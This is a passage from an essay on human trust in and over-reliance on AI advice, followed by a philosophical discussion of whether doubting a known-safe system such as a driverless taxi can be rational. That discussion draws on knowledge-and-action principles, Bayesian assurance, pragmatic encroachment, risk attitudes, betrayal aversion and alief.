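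Other experiments are more encouraging. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered 72.5% of law-school admission questions correctly when a language model explained the AI's predictions, compared with 48.5% when they saw only the predictions. In the fact-checking task from *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), explanations did not increase over-reliance, and participants often used the provided evidence to spot persuasive but misleading explanations.

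It may matter whether people can check the explanation. Everything needed to check an argument in a law-school question is on the page. But a patient who reads that a mole looks harmless because its border is regular may not know whether the border is regular, or whether a regular border is a good reason to think the mole is harmless.

Displaying an AI system's uncertainty helps only as far as its internal confidence reflects its accuracy. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) found that people relied too much on an AI that overstated its confidence and too little on one that understated it. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* reports that matching the wording of a model's explanations to its internal confidence narrowed the gap between people's confidence and the model's accuracy.

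### Thinking first

Another remedy is to make people think before they see or accept the advice. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje et al., 2026) found that delaying the AI's advice and showing it selectively reduced over-reliance. But people also ignored correct advice more often, the same problem Bo and colleagues found with warnings.

The kind of prompt also affects how accurately people judge AI output. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people reviewed plans and drafts written by AI, some with errors added on purpose. They were best at judging whether there were errors when the interface prompted them to think about the plan's assumptions. Those who got "what if" questions instead were less accurate than people who got no prompt.

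*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025) tests a system that gives reasons for its answer when a user's trust is low and reasons against it when trust is high. When members of the public answered science questions and doctors made diagnoses, this cut inappropriate reliance by up to 38% and improved accuracy by up to 20%. The result is among the more promising, although a company that wants people to use its product more may not want it to give reasons against its own answers.

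*Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (de Jong, 2026) points out that researchers have mostly tested such methods within single sessions. Someone who stops to think when a prompt appears on the first day could be clicking it away without thinking by the hundredth.

### Distrusting AI and relying on it anyway

Many people who tell pollsters that they distrust AI probably accept wrong answers from it. This is possible because pollsters ask about AI in general, including its makers and its effect on jobs, while a user has to decide whether to accept one answer, often in a hurry.

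A person can consistently say they distrust a system and still accept its wrong answers. Suppose someone believes that a chatbot is right 70% of the time on questions with two possible answers, and could only guess without it. They might tell a pollster that they don't much trust it. But if they can't tell which answers are wrong, they should accept all of them, including the wrong ones, because guessing would be right only 50% of the time. If the chatbot really is right 70% of the time, their trust is perfectly calibrated, but a researcher who counted only the wrong answers they accepted would conclude that they trusted it far too much.

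Lowering people's reported trust in a system may therefore not change how much they rely on it. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface that breaks a chatbot's answers about research papers into separate claims and links them to evidence. When using this interface, the 26 participants reported less trust in the model, by 0.44 standard deviations, but their reliance on its answers did not change significantly. A study this small could have missed a modest change. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviewed other experiments and also found that drops in reported trust did not consistently lead to matching changes in reliance.

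Irlenbusch describes a similar pattern with privacy, where people say they are very concerned about their data but disclose a lot of it. He argues that they may still care but be tired, distracted or unable to work out how disclosure could harm them. Similarly, people who accept a chatbot's answer at the end of a long day may care whether it is right but be too tired to check.

Trust questionnaires are somewhat useful, but researchers can't use them in place of counting the mistakes people catch. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people who reported more trust in technology were more likely to accept faulty answers, according to PsyPost. But in the 1993 experiment on complacency that Lee and See describe, people who scored as more complacent caught more of the machine's failures.

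Employers could get that count by planting known mistakes in a system's output. If a worker catches 8 of 20, they probably miss more than half of the real mistakes too, as long as the planted ones are about as hard to spot. Airports already test security staff this way, with software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-rays of real bags. Seeing weapons more often may also make the staff less likely to miss a real one.

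## If someone knows a system is safe, can doubt about it still be rational?

A passenger who has no doubts about a driverless taxi's safety may still refuse it because they distrust its owner's goodwill, object to the owner's power, or think somebody ought to stay vigilant. Suppose none of these reasons applies, the fares are the same, and the passenger only wants to get home unhurt. If they know that the driverless taxi is less likely to injure them than one with a human driver, can they still rationally refuse it for fear of being hurt?

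### Acting on what one knows

A doctor who uses a needle without knowing it is safe is negligent, even if the doctor felt confident and the needle turns out to be fine. In *Knowledge and Action* (2008), Hawthorne and Stanley use examples like this to argue that when the best option depends on whether a claim is true, it is appropriate to treat the claim as a reason for acting if and only if one knows it.

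The passenger's choice depends on whether the driverless taxi is less likely to injure them. They should take it if it is, and take the other taxi if it isn't. So a passenger who knows that the driverless taxi is less likely to injure them may act on that knowledge. The principle only permits this, because Hawthorne and Stanley think requiring people to use everything they know would be too demanding. But they combine it with a decision theory in which everything a person knows has a probability of 1. That leaves no chance that the human driver is safer, so a passenger who cares only about avoiding injury has to prefer the driverless taxi and would be inconsistent if they refused it for fear of injury.

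Knowing that a car is safe is different from knowing that it won't crash today. Hawthorne and Stanley imagine someone with one of 10,000 tickets in a lottery with a $5,000 prize. The ticket will almost certainly lose, but its owner doesn't know that it will, and it is worth 50 cents on average, so it would be absurd to sell it for a cent on the grounds that it will lose. Similarly, a passenger who knows that a car is safe shouldn't leave their seat belt undone on the grounds that there will be no crash. They can fasten it without doubting that the car is safe.

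### What an assurance is worth

The argument applies only to people who know that the system is safe. Engineers may know this, but they can't pass their knowledge on to passengers just by announcing it.

Suppose a passenger thinks there is a 70% chance that a new system is safe, and its developer then declares it safe. The developer would always say this about a safe system, but would also say it about 80% of unsafe ones, perhaps out of optimism or because it needs the sales. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the system is safe is now

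0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8)

The declaration has raised the passenger's confidence to about 74%, an increase of only four percentage points. The passenger would learn much more if this developer stayed silent, because it would fail to declare a system safe only if the system was unsafe.

Approval from an auditor who passed every safe system but only 5% of unsafe ones would raise the 70% probability of safety to about 98%. To raise it to 99%, the auditor could pass no more than about 2.4% of unsafe systems. So a passenger who has heard only from the developer can reasonably doubt a system that its engineers know to be safe, because the passenger and the engineers have different evidence. Some people who refused a "100 percent safe" robotaxi may have been in the same position as this passenger.

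### When a mistake would be costly

Even good evidence may not be enough for knowledge if a mistake would have serious consequences. Stanley (2005) argued that whether a person knows something depends partly on how much is at stake for them, a view called pragmatic encroachment. In a well-known example, Hannah plans to deposit a cheque on Saturday because she remembers that the bank was open on a Saturday two weeks ago. If it hardly matters when she deposits the cheque, most people would say she knows that the bank will be open. If missing the deposit would ruin her, they may say she doesn't know, although her memory is just as good.

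In Fantl and McGrath's version, people know something only if the gap between their evidence and perfect evidence makes no difference to what they should do. Suppose the evidence gives a 99% chance that a software update for a car is safe. One driver would gain 1 from a safe update and lose 20 from an unsafe one. Installing it is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 20 = 0.79 on average, so the driver should install it, just as they should if they had perfect evidence that it was safe. A fleet manager with the same evidence would also gain 1 from a safe update but lose 1,000 from an unsafe one. The manager would lose about 9 on average by installing it, so should not. By this standard, the driver may know that the update is safe, but the manager does not. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Knowledge in an Uncertain World* discusses a broader claim that Fantl and McGrath later defended, that anything a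 person knows is well enough supported to justify any action.

Pragmatic encroachment also helps Hawthorne and Stanley with an awkward result of their theory. If whatever people know has a probability of 1, they should be willing to bet on it at any odds and with any number of lives at stake. One of their replies is that the knowledge disappears when the stakes rise. They admit that this doesn't help with a bet that risks only three dollars to win a tiny fraction of a penny. Anyone relying on this reply alone would have to say that someone who knows they would win should take that bet.

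Critics answer that people can know something and still need to check it. A surgeon who examined a patient in the morning knows which kidney is diseased, but she should still check the notes before she cuts. A supporter of pragmatic encroachment could say that she doesn't know until she checks. Both sides agree that she should check, so their disagreement makes no difference to the patient. Fantl and McGrath debate the wider issue with Baron Reed in *Do Practical Matters Affect Whether You Know?* (2014).

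High stakes therefore give people a reason to check, but not always a reason to refuse. Suppose a taxi with a human driver injures its passenger on 10 trips in every million. A passenger is 95% sure that the figure for a driverless taxi is only one in a million, but worries that it might be much higher. The driverless taxi is the better choice on average unless that higher figure is above (10 − 0.95)/0.05 = 181 trips in every million, about 18 times the human rate. With so much at stake, the passenger may not count as knowing that the driverless taxi is safer, but they still have no good reason to choose the one with a human driver.

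Baumann (2024), in *What's A(t) Stake?*, points out that philosophers have rarely examined what "stakes" means, and separates the stakes of an event from those of an action. These are very different for the passenger, because a crash could kill them, but choosing one taxi over the other changes their chance of injury by only about nine in a million. The fleet manager, by contrast, may be able to wait a week for more tests instead of installing the update today. When waiting does little harm and a mistake would be disastrous, a small doubt can justify a delay.

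Hawthorne and Stanley also distinguish between whether someone acted well and what the action reveals about their habits. Suppose that when a lift inspector feels she knows a brake works, she is right 999 times in 1,000. In those 999 cases, she would be acting on knowledge if she skipped the test. But she can't tell which case is the exception. If she inspects 2,000 such lifts a year, always skipping the test would leave about two bad brakes in service. Her employer should therefore require the test every time, even for brakes she knows are good.

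### New evidence and doubts about the checker

Knowing something can seem to justify ignoring any evidence against it. If a passenger knows that a car is safe, then any evidence that it is unsafe must be misleading, and it is sensible to ignore evidence that one knows is misleading. So the passenger could apparently decide now to ignore every future crash report. Saul Kripke raised this puzzle, called the dogmatism paradox, in a 1972 lecture, and Gilbert Harman published a solution the following year.

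Harman answers that a person can lose this knowledge when they get new evidence. Suppose the passenger is 99.9% sure that the car is safe, and then reads about a fault that is 50 times as likely to appear in an unsafe car as in a safe one. The odds that the car is safe fall from 999:1 to about 20:1, which is a probability of about 95%. A second, independent report of the same strength would lower the probability to about 29%. By then the passenger no longer knows the car is safe, so they can't use that knowledge to dismiss the reports.

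This explains why people should stay open to new evidence, but not why they should doubt the car's safety before any arrives. A passenger can be sure today that a car is safe and still be willing to reconsider if it is recalled tomorrow.

New evidence can also make someone reasonably doubt a system that is safe. Suppose an engineer has a sound proof that the gate between an AI driver and a car's controls always enforces its speed rule. She then learns of a bug in the proof checker. She thinks there is a 5% chance that the bug affected this proof, and without the proof she would be only 70% confident in the gate. Her confidence should fall from near certainty to about 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.7, or 98.5%. Even though the proof is sound, her doubt is reasonable until she runs the proof through a checker that doesn't have the bug.

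However, while she doubts that the gate works, she doesn't know that it does. She knew before she heard about the bug, and she can know again after the second check. But the general possibility that any checker might have a bug gives her no new reason for doubt, because she should have allowed for it when she first accepted the proof.

### Attitudes to risk

A passenger might accept all the figures but give more weight than other people to the chance of something going wrong. In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), the philosopher Lara Buchak argues that this can be rational. Suppose a trip goes well with probability *p* and otherwise ends in a crash. In her theory, its value is

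value of a crash + *r*(*p*) × (value of a good trip − value of a crash)

The function *r* describes the person's attitude to risk. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the calculation gives the ordinary average. A cautious person might have *r*(*p*) = *p*². If the chance of a crash is one in a million, *p* is 0.999999 and *p*² is about 0.999998. The cautious person then gives the crash as much weight as someone using the ordinary average would give a two-in-a-million chance of a crash.

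This cautious passenger would pay about twice as much to avoid a small risk. If they put the cost of an injury crash at $100,000, they would pay a little under $4 extra for a perfectly safe five-mile trip, instead of a little under $2.

But this kind of caution can't justify choosing the more dangerous of two otherwise identical rides. If the other taxi has a five-in-a-million chance of the same crash, the cautious passenger treats it as ten in a million. This widens the difference between the taxis from four in a million to eight, which gives the passenger an even stronger reason to take the safer one. Any function *r* that rises with *p* puts the two taxis in the same order. A very cautious person might still reasonably stay at home rather than take either taxi.

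Some people dislike unknown probabilities more than known ones. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described two urns, one with 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and another with 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn whether the winning colour is red or black. No single estimate of the second urn's contents can explain this, because if they think it has fewer than 50 red balls, they should prefer the second urn when black wins.

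This preference could make sense if people judge each option by the worst probability that the evidence allows. At the usual 5% threshold, Waymo's record on deaths is consistent with a rate of up to about 2.3 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, just above the rough human rate of 2.2. Someone who cared only about deaths and judged Waymo by that worst-case rate could narrowly justify choosing a human driver. For injuries, the same method gives a worst-case rate for Waymo that is less than a quarter of the human rate, so it would not justify that choice.

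The person who chooses a human driver for fear of a fatal crash doesn't know that Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths. If they knew this, every death rate they took seriously for Waymo would be below the human rate, so their dislike of unknown probabilities could no longer justify the choice.

### Betrayal by a safety device

The comparison between the two taxis assumed that both expose the passenger to the same harm. But many people seem to think a death is worse if something meant to protect them causes it. *The Betrayal Aversion Elicitation Task* (Aimone, Ball and King-Casas, 2015) describes a 2003 experiment in which Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff tested this. People chose between two cars with different air bags. In the first, a driver in a serious accident had a 2% chance of dying. In the second, the chance was 1%, plus a 0.01% chance that the force of the air bag opening would kill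 a driver who would otherwise have survived.

More than two thirds chose the first car. They understood the numbers, because people preferred a 1.01% risk to a 2% risk when none of the risk came from an air bag. In 10,000 serious accidents, the first car would lead to 200 deaths and the second to 101. To avoid one death caused by an air bag, these people accepted 100 more deaths from crashes. Their choice would minimise expected harm only if being killed by an air bag were more than 100 times as bad as being killed by the crash.

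Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Trust, risk and betrayal*, looked for the same aversion between people. Participants could keep $10 or take a gamble that paid either $15 or $8. In one version, chance decided the result. In another, a stranger decided, and would earn $15 for giving the participant $15 but $22 for giving them $8. Participants stated the lowest probability of getting $15 at which they would gamble. Someone who cared only about average winnings would state two in seven, or about 29%.

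| Who or what decided | Average probability participants required |
|---|---|
| Chance, with no second person involved | 37% |
| Chance, which also set a second person's payment | 32% |
| The second person | 54% |

The gamble pays $11.78 on average at 54% and $10.24 at 32%, so participants wanted about $1.50 more before they would depend on a stranger instead of on chance. *Betrayal Aversion* (Bohnet, Greig and colleagues, 2008) found that people in Brazil, China, Oman, Switzerland, Turkey and the United States were also less willing to take a risk when another person controlled the outcome.

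The size of the effect is uncertain. Each version of the 2004 experiment had only 25 to 31 people making the choice, and Bohnet and Zeckhauser acknowledge that participants may have disliked losing control or having to judge a stranger, rather than the prospect of betrayal. Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2011) note that a 2007 study only partly replicated the result. Aimone and colleagues had the same 56 people play both a trust game and a game of chance, with odds from the same source. About 45% required better odds when a person decided than when chance did, while 32% did the opposite. On average, the required odds differed by only four percentage points. People who disliked betrayal were not significantly more averse to risk in general, which suggests that the two attitudes are separate.

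There is good evidence that people's choice of air bag partly reflects a bias. In *Safety First?*, Koehler and Gershoff (2011) found that people chose the safer option more often when something dampened their emotional response. According to Time's *Why People Reject Things That Keep Them Safe*, seeing the risks on a graph and choosing for somebody else both had this effect. People also minded a death less if it happened because the air bag failed to open. A person who picks the riskier car for themselves and the safer one for a friend probably doesn't believe that a death caused by an air bag is 100 times worse.

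Koehler and Gershoff don't think betrayal aversion is always a mistake. In *Betrayal aversion is reasonable* (2005), they reply to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who had argued that a sensible rule about punishing betrayal misfires when people apply it to safety products. They argue that a death caused by a safety product can do wider damage, for example by leaving the victim's family unable to trust car makers or safety agencies. They agree that it would be unreasonable to avoid betrayal whatever the consequences. Disliking betrayal can also be useful, since Aimone and Houser (2011) found that people reciprocated more in groups that included betrayal-averse members. This dislike could give the maker of an air bag a reason to be careful, but it can't change how often the air bag itself kills.

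People are entitled to care about how they die as well as how likely they are to die, but a moderate preference of this kind would not change the choice of car. If a death caused by the air bag counted as ten times as bad as any other, the second car's total would equal 110 ordinary deaths, still far below 200. A preference strong enough to reverse the choice is hard to defend, especially if it weakens when people look at a graph. Even someone who really has that preference doesn't doubt that the second car is safer, but wants something other than the lowest risk of death.

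It is also unclear whether an aversion to betrayal would favour a driverless taxi or one with a human driver. The driverless taxi might injure a passenger it was supposed to protect, but the human driver might do the same by choosing to drive drunk.

### Fear without doubt

People can also be afraid of something they believe is safe. In a 2008 paper, the philosopher Tamar Gendler described visitors to a glass walkway high above the Grand Canyon. They believe the glass will hold them, or they wouldn't step onto it, but they still tremble. Gendler calls this kind of automatic reaction an alief, to distinguish it from a belief. A belief ought to change when the evidence does, while an alief depends more on habit and on how things look and feel.

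A passenger who watches a steering wheel turn by itself may be afraid, even if they have studied the crash statistics and accept them. One way to tell this fear from doubt is to see what the passenger recommends to others. Someone who is only afraid might still send a friend home in the car, but someone who doubts that it is safe would not.

Fear can still be evidence if it responds to danger. A mechanic who feels uneasy about a car may have noticed a strange noise without realising it. As with the developer's declaration, it matters whether the fear would have occurred without the danger. If visitors would tremble just as much on sound glass as on cracked glass, their trembling is no evidence of a crack.

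Hawthorne and Stanley discuss someone who knows they turned off the coffee pot but feels anxious about it after leaving home. They suggest that this person shouldn't treat the anxiety as a reason to go back and check, although doing so would be easy to excuse. They also mention a man who can't stop believing his hands are dirty after he has washed them. He knows this about himself and is right to disregard the belief.

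Fear is unpleasant, though, so avoiding it can be a good reason to act. Someone might go home because worrying about the coffee pot would otherwise spoil their day, not because the pot might be on. A frightened passenger might likewise be willing to pay $10 to avoid terror on a five-mile trip. If a human driver costs $5 more, and the extra safety of the driverless taxi is probably worth less than $2 to them, they can reasonably choose the human driver. They would be making a mistake only if they thought they were paying for safety. Since aliefs can fade with habit, taking a few short rides in the driverless taxi might be better for them in the end than paying the extra $5 for years.
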